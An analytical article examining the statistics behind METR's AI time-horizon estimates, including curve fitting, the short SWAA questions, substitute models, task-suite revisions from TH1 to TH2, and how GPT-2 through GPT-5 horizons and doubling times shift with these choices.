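Two models' horizons can differ reliably even when their confidence intervals overlap. If the same choice of tasks would raise both horizons, the gap between them is more certain than either one. METR could show this by computing both horizons on each bootstrap resample and reporting an interval for their ratio. Its published intervals come from a separate bootstrap for each model, so readers can't tell from the chart how certain the gap is.

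### One slope for all models

METR gives each model its own slope, but Barry tried giving all models the same one. To compare the two approaches, he left out one task family at a time, fitted the curve to the rest, and checked how well the curve predicted the model's results on the family he had left out. Of all the curves he tried, the one with the shared slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with a wider set of scores, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12.

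This suggests that most of the differences between the models' fitted slopes are noise. A separate slope for each model lets its curve fit more closely the few tasks that happen to be informative about that model, but the closer fit doesn't carry over to new tasks.

The choice can change the horizon a lot. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a shared slope lowers the 50% horizon from 12 hours to a little over 8. Opus 4.6 is an extreme case because its horizon is near the upper end of the task suite, where few tasks are long enough to constrain the curve. Barry's alternative curves generally changed other models' horizons less. However, Nguyen and Fithian, who did not assume that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, got noticeably different horizons for models of GPT-4's era.

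Barry also found that improving a model's results can lower its horizon under METR's method. When he altered the results of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under METR's formula, a strong model should pass very short tasks almost every time, so a few failures on them make the fitted curve shallower, and it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

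### The correction of March 2026

The mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 also made the curves too shallow. When METR's software chose *h* and β, it multiplied the fit to the data by 10 and subtracted β², which penalised steep slopes. Statisticians often use this kind of penalty, called regularisation, to stop a curve from following noise. But pulling every slope towards zero makes little sense here, because a slope of zero would mean that longer tasks are no harder than short ones.

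A flattened curve still has to match the model's overall success rate, so it pivots around a point somewhere in the middle of the range of task lengths. The mistake therefore shortened the 50% horizons of weak models, which fall below that point, and lengthened those of strong models, which fall above it.

Barry reports that fixing the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The change was smaller for earlier models' 50% horizons but larger for their 80% horizons, which had been too low. METR left the penalty in its code but now multiplies the fit by 100,000 instead of 10, so the penalty has no practical effect.

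GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds was estimated before the correction. If the correction added 10% to it, the increase between the two models would be about 110-fold instead of 120-fold, which is a small change compared with the confidence intervals. Kwa and colleagues had found that the long-run trend was not sensitive to the strength of the penalty.

### Is half the time good enough?

Gary Marcus objected to the 50% threshold because a system that succeeds half the time is not reliable. The 80% horizons partly address this objection, and they are very short for the four GPT models. The slopes in this table follow from each model's two horizons, as for GPT-3.5.

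| Model | Version | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied slope β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | TH1 | about 2 seconds | 0 seconds, after rounding | – |
| GPT-3 | TH1 | about 9 seconds | about 2 seconds | roughly 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | TH1 | about 36 seconds | about 10 seconds | 1.08 |
| GPT-4 | TH1 | 5.4 minutes | about 1 minute | roughly 0.8 |
| GPT-4 | TH1.1, corrected | about 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 0.74 |

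GPT-2's 80% horizon can't really be zero. With a 50% horizon of 2 seconds and a slope of about 1, the formula gives half a second. The quickest SWAA questions take about a second, so this estimate is an extrapolation to tasks shorter than any METR has.

METR had a good statistical reason to choose 50%. At that point the slope, β, drops out of the formula and the horizon is *h*. Any other horizon also depends on β, which is hard to estimate. For recent models, Barry found that reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% but could double the 80% horizon. Errors in the human times also tend to make the 80% horizons too short.

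A model that succeeds half the time does many tasks every time and many others never, because repeated runs of the same task usually all succeed or all fail. Someone who knew which tasks the model always completes could rely on it for those. But METR's scale doesn't identify them, because it uses only task length.

METR's main reply is that the trend is the same at an 80% success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days, compared with 212 days for the 50% horizon. That addresses how fast models are improving, but Marcus is right about what they can be trusted to do now, which was his point.

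The agreement between the 50% and 80% trends is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. If all the models had the same slope, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two doubling times would match. The close match is mainly evidence that the fitted slopes have not drifted much over the years. Thomas Kwa wrote in a reply to Moss on LessWrong that the 80% figure had begun as an afterthought.

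Moss pointed out that "80% success" can mean two things. One is the length at which the model passes a task of average difficulty for that length 80% of the time. The other is the length at which it passes 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks, including the unusually hard ones. The two definitions agree at 50%, but at 80% Moss's estimates differ by roughly a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimates 21 minutes under the first definition and 0.8 minutes under the second, and METR's published figure is 15 minutes.

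Moss first took METR's method to be close to the first definition. Kwa and Barry replied that it is closer to the second, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks of a given length, and Moss withdrew his claim. Everyone in the exchange agreed that the second definition is the useful one but disagreed on the horizons it gives. Barry's reanalysis put recent models' 80% horizons at about twice METR's figures, while Moss's put them far below those figures.

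METR says it doesn't have the tasks to measure horizons at higher success rates. It says a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time. One broken task would also matter much more. If a model fails one task out of 100 because that task has a bug, its measured failure rate is 1% when it should be zero.

The formula still produces a 99% horizon, but for the early models the result is implausible. With the slopes in the table, it is about half a second for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's 50% horizon is almost seven times as long as GPT-3.5's, but its curve is shallower, so the difference disappears at 99%. If the two models shared a slope, as Barry's test favours, GPT-4's horizon would be almost seven times as long at every success rate. METR expects the true trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends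 at 50% and 80%, but it can't yet test this with its tasks.

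## How the three models before GPT-4 were measured

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 fail almost every task that takes a person a minute or longer, so their horizons come almost entirely from the 66 short questions of SWAA. The early part of METR's trend line therefore depends on how comparable those questions are to the longer tasks. GPT-4 passes some of the tasks that take a person a few minutes and fails others, so METR can estimate its horizon from tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon.

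### Why METR wrote the short questions

METR first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench, without SWAA, according to the revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The horizon doubled about every six months, but the error bars were very wide because the releases spanned only two years and the only two models from 2023 were versions of GPT-4. When the team used only the models from 2024, the doubling time fell to about three months. They concluded that no forecast from such data would be robust.

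To track progress over a longer period, METR had to measure older models, but HCAST was too hard for them. So it wrote easier tasks, which lowered the shortest human time in the suite from one minute to under two seconds. METR reasoned that office work consists partly of single steps that take less than a minute, such as deciding which file to open.

Easy benchmarks already existed, including LAMBADA, in which a model supplies the missing last word of a passage, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Kwa and colleagues argue that the SWAA tasks belong on the same scale as the longer tasks because the SWAA steps also occur inside them, whereas LAMBADA and GSM8K test skills with no direct use in software engineering. This argument is convincing for choosing a file, which is part of fixing almost any bug, but less so for mental arithmetic.

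### The five kinds of question

Three of the five families are multiple choice. In file selection, the model picks the file that has a certain property or the one to read in a given situation. In alert triage, it picks the team at a company that should investigate an alert, and in request routing, it picks the action to take in response to a request. In the other two families, the model fills in a blank. The blank is a single missing word of code in one family and the answer to a simple sum in the other, where the sum may come with a short story about software.

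In one file-selection question, the model must pick which of credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py and launcher_win.exe is most likely to contain a password. Rein told AXRP that GPT-2 gets it right. He would bet that BERT, a Google language model from 2018, could too, but METR didn't test anything older than GPT-2.

METR wrote all the questions before running any AI model on them, and used a separate practice set to work out how to prompt the models. This prevented anyone from selecting questions that made the trend look straight. METR dropped only questions that its own staff had got wrong.

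Kwa and colleagues say they concentrated on tasks of 2 to 15 seconds to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. This was sensible, but it means that any model that gets some SWAA questions right and others wrong will have a horizon of seconds.

### How the models answered

GPT-2 and GPT-3 only continue a text, so METR gave them questions in a few-shot prompt. This prompt shows the model several solved examples and then the new question, which makes an answer the natural continuation. The models had no tools for these questions.

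Rein described another method for multiple-choice questions. A language model assigns a probability to any continuation, so a tester can take the most probable of the four options as the model's answer. Rein could not remember which method METR had used. The choice could affect GPT-2's score, since comparing probabilities always gives one of the four options, while a weak model that writes freely may produce something that isn't an option. Rein added that comparing probabilities can't work for much longer tasks, which have no short list of possible answers.

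Kwa and colleagues report these average success rates:

| Model | SWAA (1 to 30 seconds) | HCAST (1 minute and longer) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | not run |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% |

SWAA separates the first three models well, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ on it by only three percentage points, or about two of its 66 questions. HCAST separates GPT-4 from the others but not GPT-3 from GPT-3.5. Neither set of tasks measures both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 well, so the estimated gap between them depends on how the two sets are combined.

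### Stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

The GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 rows show results for substitute models, because OpenAI no longer offers the originals. METR ran davinci-002 in place of the original GPT-3, called davinci, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in place of the two models that made up GPT-3.5, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002. It plotted the substitutes at the originals' release dates, May 2020 and March 2022.

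Kwa and colleagues chose these two models because OpenAI advertises them as performing as well as the models they replace. METR could not check this because the originals were no longer available. OpenAI released both replacements in 2023, after GPT-4. GPT-3's replacement came three years after the original and may well be somewhat better, in which case GPT-3's true horizon would be shorter than 9 seconds. This would change the shape of the trend between GPT-2 and GPT-4 but not the total increase, because METR did not use replacements for those two.

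### GPT-2's zeros

METR could not run GPT-2 on the longer tasks. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, needs room for instructions and the results of earlier commands, and GPT-2 can't read that much text at once. METR therefore entered a zero for GPT-2 on all 104 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, out of 170 tasks in total.

Kwa and colleagues assumed that GPT-2 would score zero on these tasks because davinci-002, a far more capable model, did. They also found that removing GPT-2's zeros had a negligible effect on their results. With a horizon of 2 seconds and a slope of about 1, the formula gives GPT-2 a 3% chance of success on a one-minute task and less than 1% on a four-minute task, so the zeros add almost no information beyond the results on the short questions.

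### The break at one minute

The join between the two sets of tasks is a bigger problem. Kwa and colleagues say their curves fit fairly well but note a jump in success rates at one minute, where SWAA ends and HCAST begins. There are also few tasks around that length, because most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes. They say this gap limits their ability to measure horizons in between.

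GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds falls in the gap between the longest SWAA question and the shortest HCAST task. If a model passed every question up to 30 seconds and failed every task from one minute, any horizon between those lengths would fit its results equally well. GPT-3.5 comes close to that, with 95% below the gap and 1% above it, so its horizon is an estimate that comes from a curve fitted across a region with no data.

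The fitted curve gives GPT-3.5 a 37% chance of completing a one-minute task, yet according to one caption in the paper, every model from before 2023 scored zero on everything outside SWAA. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the table of results gives GPT-3.5 1% rather than zero, which would be about eight passes in nearly 800 runs, and few HCAST tasks are as short as a minute. If the HCAST tasks were split evenly among lengths of 4 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours, the curve would predict an average success rate of just under 4%, a few percentage points above the real result.

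The curve also fits poorly on short tasks. It gives GPT-3.5 an 80% chance of success on a 10-second question, although the model got 95% of SWAA right. The curve is too low before the gap and too high after it, as expected when a gradual curve is fitted to a sudden drop. Some of this misfit may come from the curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026, since the mistake made every curve too shallow and GPT-3.5's published figures predate the correction.

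There are several reasons to expect scores to drop between SWAA and HCAST. A SWAA question takes one step, while an HCAST task requires a series of commands, each written in a set format. Kwa and colleagues describe a run in which davinci-002, after being reminded of the format, listed five commands in a format of its own, ending with a submission. None of them counted, so GPT-3's zero on HCAST partly reflects its inability to use the tools. METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time improving the setups for o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but used the same scaffold with at most minor variations for every other model. More work on GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 might have turned a few failures into passes.

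Longer tasks also allow failures that a single question does not, such as repeating an action that has already failed. METR's staff examined 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and attributed 12 of them to this kind of repetition.

The timing rules change at the same point, because METR counts the time spent reading general instructions only for the longer tasks. A refit of METR's later data is consistent with this explanation. Nguyen and Fithian let task difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If short HCAST tasks consist largely of reading instructions and getting the tools to work, a 2-minute task and a 30-minute task would share much of what makes them hard for a model. The refit provides little evidence about the join between SWAA and HCAST, though, since most of its 26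 models pass nearly every SWAA question.

The horizon grew fastest across the join. These figures all come from TH1:

| Step | Time between releases | Growth in horizon | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 15 months | 4.5-fold | about 7 months |
| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | 22 months | 4-fold | 11 months |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 12 months | 9-fold | about 4 months |

More than 40% of the doublings between GPT-2 and GPT-4 fall in the last quarter of the period. GPT-4 may have been an unusually large advance, and its ability to use tools is a real improvement over GPT-3.5. But the change of test also widens the gap between the two models, because counting reading time makes GPT-4's horizon longer and failures to use the tools make GPT-3.5's shorter. With only these two sets of tasks, METR can't separate the advance from the effect of changing the test. New tasks of 20 seconds to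 4 minutes, timed under one rule, would help.

### What 2 seconds means when a model can guess

METR's formula does not account for lucky guesses on the four-option questions. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 METR post that estimates horizons on other benchmarks, adds a parameter for chance. The parameter is 1/*n* for a question with *n* options, zero for a fill-in-the-blank question, and 1/1000 for a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The revised paper still does not account for chance in METR's own horizons.

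The size of the effect on GPT-2 depends on how many SWAA questions are multiple choice. METR recorded four human attempts at each multiple-choice question and three at each of the others, 249 in all. If those attempts all belong to the final 66 questions, then 51 are multiple choice and 15 are not. A model that only guessed would then get about 13 of the 66 right, or 19%.

GPT-2 scored 40%. Suppose that it knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions, guesses on the other multiple-choice questions and fails the other blanks. Then

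0.40 = (51/66) × (*k* + (1 − *k*)/4) + (15/66) × *k*,

which gives *k* ≈ 0.26. GPT-2 knows about a quarter of the answers, and the remainder of its score is luck. The same sum for GPT-3 turns 65% into 57%.

These shares can be converted into horizons because, with a slope of 1, a model's horizon is proportional to its odds of success on questions of a given length. The correction lowers GPT-2's odds from 0.67 to 0.34, so its horizon falls from 2 seconds to about 1. GPT-3's horizon falls from 9 seconds to about 6. These figures show only the rough size of the effect, because the calculation treats all the questions as equally long and ignores METR's weights. The assumption about guessing fits well if METR compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. If GPT-2 instead wrote its answers freely, it may sometimes have written something that was not an option, and guessing would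 have helped it less.

If GPT-2's horizon were 1 second, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would double, from 120-fold to 240-fold with GPT-4 at 4 minutes, or from about 160-fold to about 320-fold with GPT-4 at its TH1 horizon of 5.4 minutes. A 1-second horizon would also be at the bottom of SWAA, whose quickest questions take about a second. METR warns in the same post that horizons estimated from a benchmark's overall score can be badly wrong when they are far from the length of its typical task, and GPT-2's is already near the bottom of the range before any correction. "About 2 seconds" means that GPT-2 gets roughly half of the easiest questions right, some of them by luck, and the scale has no shorter questions that could show what it does reliably.

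### Predicting the early models from the later ones

METR checks the join without the short questions by fitting a trend line to the models of 2023 to 2025 using only HCAST and RE-Bench, extending it backwards, and seeing whether the three older models fall near it. In the first version of the paper, the time horizon on this line doubled every 191 days, compared with 212 days for the full fit from 2019 to 2025 with SWAA. The revised version, which includes newer models such as OpenAI's o3, gives 172 and 207 days. Kwa and colleagues say the difference is within the margin of error and the trends agree.

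Halving GPT-4's TH1 horizon of 5.4 minutes once per doubling time converts the check into seconds. The result is approximate because METR's line may not pass exactly through GPT-4.

| Model | Measured horizon | Predicted, doubling every 191 days | Predicted, doubling every 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds | 8 seconds | 5 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 86 seconds | 74 seconds |

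The first prediction is close for GPT-2 and GPT-3. This agreement was not guaranteed, since different people did the two sets of tasks under different rules, and the people who wrote the SWAA questions had not yet seen any AI results. If the short and long tasks had measured quite different things, GPT-2 could easily have got nearly all the questions right or none of them. But GPT-3.5's measured horizon is less than half the predicted one, as one would expect if the join makes GPT-3.5 look too weak.

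However, the test is much less demanding than the table suggests. The early end of the line depends on only two models from 2023, both versions of GPT-4. A line through the 2024 models alone has a doubling time of about three months and would put GPT-2 at 4 milliseconds if extended back from GPT-4 in the same way. The prediction's success therefore depends heavily on which models are included. The agreement for GPT-2 and GPT-3 also worsened when METR added newer models.

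SWAA could not have contradicted the prediction by much either. Its questions take 1 to 30 seconds, so a model that passes some and fails others will get a horizon of roughly that length. SWAA could have given GPT-2 a horizon about 20 times longer than the predicted 1.4 seconds, but not one much shorter, because it can't measure much below a second.

The check also can't detect a moderate error where the SWAA and HCAST times join. Even the full fit, which uses more models and a longer period, has a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for its doubling time. Extrapolating back from GPT-4 at the two ends of that interval gives GPT-2 a time horizon of 0.6 seconds or 4.4 seconds, and the interval for the line without SWAA must be wider. The backward prediction is good evidence against a hundredfold mismatch between SWAA's seconds and HCAST's minutes, but it would miss a twofold or threefold one, which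 is about what the time spent reading instructions could cause.

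## How GPT-4's horizon moved when the tasks changed

The backward prediction would not reveal a twofold error in the gap between GPT-2's horizon, measured in seconds, and GPT-4's, measured in minutes. METR's January 2026 revision gives a more direct idea of how large such errors can be, because it changed the tasks but not the models. METR replaced or altered many of its longer tasks and ran 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, including both versions of GPT-4.

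METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks in TH1 to 228 in TH1.1 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also changed 53 of the tasks it kept, giving 27 a new definition, 13 a new human time, and 13 both. All the added tasks are HCAST tasks that the original paper left out and that later passed METR's quality checks. Most of the removed and changed tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work.

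That leaves 102 unchanged tasks, fewer than half of the new suite. METR didn't break down the changes by set in its announcement, but if none of the 66 SWAA questions changed, only 36 of the original 104 longer tasks are unchanged. GPT-4's horizon depends mainly on the longer tasks.

METR also changed the software that runs the models. It moved from Vivaria, which it had built itself in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. METR published old and new horizons side by side for seven models:

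| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

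The horizons of both GPT-4 models fell, and every horizon of about an hour or more rose. METR says the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. The November 2023 GPT-4 is an exception, since its new horizon of 3.6 minutes is below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

### Two generations, two sets of tasks

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 kept their TH1 horizons because METR did not run them again. Rerunning GPT-2 would probably have changed little. Its horizon comes from the SWAA questions, and the 73 new tasks are all HCAST tasks, on which METR would have given it zeros. With GPT-2 at 2 seconds in both versions, the steps between generations are:

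| Step | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 162-fold (7.3 doublings) | 105-fold (6.7 doublings) |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 26-fold (4.7 doublings) | 61-fold (5.9 doublings) |

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was more than six times as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the old tasks, but less than twice as large on the new ones, even though the models had not changed.

The choice of tasks also affects whether progress seems to have sped up. On TH1, the horizon doubled about every 6.7 months over the 49 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and about every 6.2 months over the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so the pace was nearly constant. On TH1.1, the doubling times are 7.3 and 4.9 months, so progress looks about 50% faster after GPT-4.

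The March 2026 correction moved the figures partway back. The corrected chart that Lee read in April gave GPT-4 about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours, so the step up to GPT-4 was roughly 120-fold and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 roughly 45-fold. The January figures are still the right ones for comparing the two versions, because both sets of figures predate the correction.

The fall in GPT-4's horizon also shrinks the sudden jump after GPT-3.5, the oddest part of the early trend. GPT-4's horizon was 9 times as long as GPT-3.5's on TH1, but at 3.5 minutes it is just under 6 times as long. Part of the jump therefore came from which HCAST tasks METR happened to have ready in March 2025.

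### Tasks, software or chance

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance in the runs, and only a small share to the switch in software from Vivaria to Inspect. The best evidence is the March 2023 GPT-4, whose horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. METR ran that model on the new tasks with Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the model, so Inspect did not cause the fall.

To measure the effect of the software, METR ran three other models on both sets of tasks under both programs. Their horizons, in minutes, were:

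| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 56 | 59 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 116 | 78 | 119 |

Under Vivaria, the change of tasks cut the horizons of GPT-4o and the March 2023 GPT-4 by about a third each, left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged and raised o3's by 23%. One model could lose that much through bad luck in its runs, but it is much less likely that two models with horizons of a few minutes would both do so while a stronger model gained. The new tasks seem to have shortened the horizons of models that work in the range of minutes and lengthened those of models in the range of hours.

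These runs used the same software, so they also show how changing the tasks alone affected the gap between two models' horizons. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 17 times GPT-4's, and on the new ones it was 33 times as long. The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5 doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks as well, because METR ran GPT-4 on Vivaria both times, while the TH1.1 figure for GPT-5 comes from Inspect.

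With the tasks unchanged, GPT-4o's horizon also fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes when METR switched its software to Inspect, as much as it fell from the change of tasks. The two losses overlap, since the horizon was 5 minutes when both changed. METR's view that the software matters little fits the new tasks better than the old ones, because the two programs gave nearly the same horizons on the new tasks.

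METR also compared success rates task by task for five models on the old suite. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, and METR concluded that both were somewhat sensitive to the setup, including prompt wording. Success rates were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher under Inspect on 31, but the difference was statistically significant on only 3 tasks. METR found no pattern in the tasks with the largest differences. Vivaria seems to have helped these two models a little on many tasks, so no single broken task explains the gap.

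On the same set of old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes on Vivaria to 164 on Inspect, although its success rates did not differ significantly between the two programs. A horizon can thus grow by a third because of differences in success that METR can't tell from chance. The March 2023 GPT-4's horizon changed by more, falling by a factor of 1.5 against Sonnet's rise of 1.3, but a fall of that size in one model could still be partly chance. It is credible as an effect of the tasks because GPT-4o's horizon fell too.

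The two versions of GPT-4 are hard to compare on TH1.1 because they appear to have run on different software. METR lists only the March version and o1-preview as exceptions to its move from Vivaria to Inspect, so the November version must have run on Inspect. On TH1, the November version's horizon was more than 50% longer than the March version's. On TH1.1 the two are about level, at 3.6 and 3.5 minutes, which taken at face value would mean that OpenAI's updates during 2023 did not improve performance on these tasks. If Inspect lowered the November version's horizon as much as it lowered GPT-4o's, its horizon on Vivaria would have been between 4.3 and 5.5 minutes, which would restore part or perhaps all of its lead.

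By the same reasoning, the March version might have had a horizon of around 3 minutes on Inspect instead of 3.5. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would then fall to about 90-fold.

### Why a few failures move GPT-4 so far

The changes in GPT-4's success rate behind these shifts are modest. With a horizon of 5.4 minutes, GPT-4 passes a 5.4-minute task half the time. With a horizon of 3.5 minutes and its TH1 slope of about 0.8, METR's formula puts its odds on that task at

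(3.5 / 5.4)^0.8 ≈ 0.71,

which is a 41% chance. So GPT-4 has to fail only nine more attempts in every hundred at tasks of this length to lose a third of its horizon. For the November version, with the same slope, the fall from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes corresponds to a drop from 50% to 33% on tasks of 8.5 minutes.

All four of METR's January figures for the two GPT-4s are between 2 and 30 minutes. If Nguyen and Fithian are right that difficulty hardly rises over this range, GPT-4's success rate declines very slowly as tasks lengthen, and the length at which it falls to 50% is poorly determined. A somewhat harder batch of five-minute tasks can then move the horizon by minutes, as METR's revision did.

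GPT-5's rise depends more on tasks of several hours. METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it has successfully timed people on only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the original 14, and it estimates the rest. If those estimates are too long, the measured horizons of strong models are too long as well. GPT-4 fails nearly all of these tasks whatever their length, so the error would exaggerate the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 but barely change the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

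The TH1.1 figure is probably the better estimate of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, because METR removed or repaired tasks it knew to be faulty and considers the new suite an improvement overall. The remaining doubt is mostly about GPT-2's horizon, which METR did not measure again.

### The doubling times in both versions

METR gives the doubling time for three periods, and the change is visible in all but the longest. The yearly growth in this table follows from the doubling times.

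| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold a year) | 131 days (6.9-fold a year) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10-fold a year) | 89 days (17-fold a year) |

The 196-day figure for TH1 updates the original paper's 212 days to include 2025 models. The TH1.1 figure for the same period comes from the combined trend line, which keeps the TH1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

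Those three early points cover more than three of the seven years and are identical in both versions. The far end of the line hardly moved either. From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 there are 13.1 doublings on TH1 and 13.2 on TH1.1. GPT-4 is near the middle of the period, so lowering its point pulls the whole line down slightly but has little effect on the slope. The fitted slope is therefore the same, though the points fit the line a little less well. METR reports that the new trend is slightly less linear.

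Because a line that starts in 2023 begins with GPT-4, lowering GPT-4's horizon and raising GPT-5's both make it steeper. METR attributes the change in the trend to these two revisions together, so part of the apparent acceleration since 2023 comes from a lower estimate of how good the 2023 models were. Some of the difference may also come from the two versions using different sets of models. TH1 has 17 models that were the best available at their release, and TH1.1 has 11.

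The 131-day doubling time lies just inside TH1's confidence interval for the period, 129 to 211 days. As METR itself points out, this is limited reassurance, because the interval shows how far the estimate might move if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept 155 of the old 170. Moving the doubling time almost to the edge of the interval is a large effect for a partial change of tasks.

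METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and calls this a natural result of updating the suite "without having a rigid selection criteria". Under Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition, a model's horizon depends on the larger collection from which METR draws its tasks, so the 5.4 and 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 are estimates for two slightly different collections. METR says that the better tasks were worth this slight change in what it measures. But METR has only described the kinds of skill the tasks should require. It has never stated a rule that would tell someone else which tasks belong in the collection, so nobody can check whether TH1 or TH1.1 represents the collection more faithfully.

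According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, the old estimate of faster growth since 2024 was speculative because it depended on six data points, but TH1.1 confirmed it. TH1.1 does support fast growth since 2024, but it isn't independent confirmation, because it shares most of its tasks and many of its models with TH1, which already showed tenfold growth a year for the same period.

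### Longer tasks in November 2026

TH1.1 soon became too easy for the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, and that METR had to build much longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and Lee reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for its time horizon. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

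METR published its next version, TH2, on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). TH2 adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful.

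Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal and Newsroom America both write that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the TH1.1 figure for models since 2023, so readers who compare it with 3.6 months will miss most of the difference between the first published trend and the latest one.

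The new tasks provide very little information about GPT-4. With a horizon of 4 minutes and a slope of 0.74, METR's formula gives GPT-4 a less than 1% chance of completing a 40-hour task, so a failure there is expected and hardly affects the estimate. Week-long tasks can make the horizon estimates for the latest models more precise, but a better estimate for GPT-4 would need more tasks lasting half a minute to half an hour.

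Longer tasks are also harder to time. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as with TH1.1's longest tasks. The comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-4 relies mostly on times that METR recorded, while comparisons between GPT-4 and the models of 2026 rely increasingly on estimates. In October, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended interpreting horizons alongside plots of task length against difficulty for AI, especially as suites add longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

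A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days TH1.1 gave for models since 2024 but shorter than the 131 days it gave for models since 2023. The LessWrong post had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. The change from 89 to 110 days could be the start of that slowdown, but it could just as easily come from the new tasks, since TH1.1 moved the doubling time by about a fifth with no change in the models, and TH2 changed the tasks more drastically.

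## Horizons on other kinds of task

METR's January 2026 revision lowered its estimate of GPT-4's horizon by about a third, although the new tasks were still software and research work. Horizons differ far more between fields. In a July 2025 post, METR estimated that the best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours on science questions and mathematics contests, but only one to a few minutes on operating a desktop computer.

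### Nine existing benchmarks

METR ran almost no new experiments for this comparison. It chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some basis for estimating how long people need for the tasks. They cover programming contests, mathematics, science, computer use, driving and questions about videos. METR then fitted nearly the same logistic model that it used for its own suite.

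For some benchmarks, METR had scores for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, which is enough to estimate both a model's horizon and its slope. For others, it had only one overall percentage. In those cases it assumed the average slope from its own suite, at which the odds of failure rise about 1.8-fold each time a task's length doubles, and looked for the horizon that would produce the model's score.

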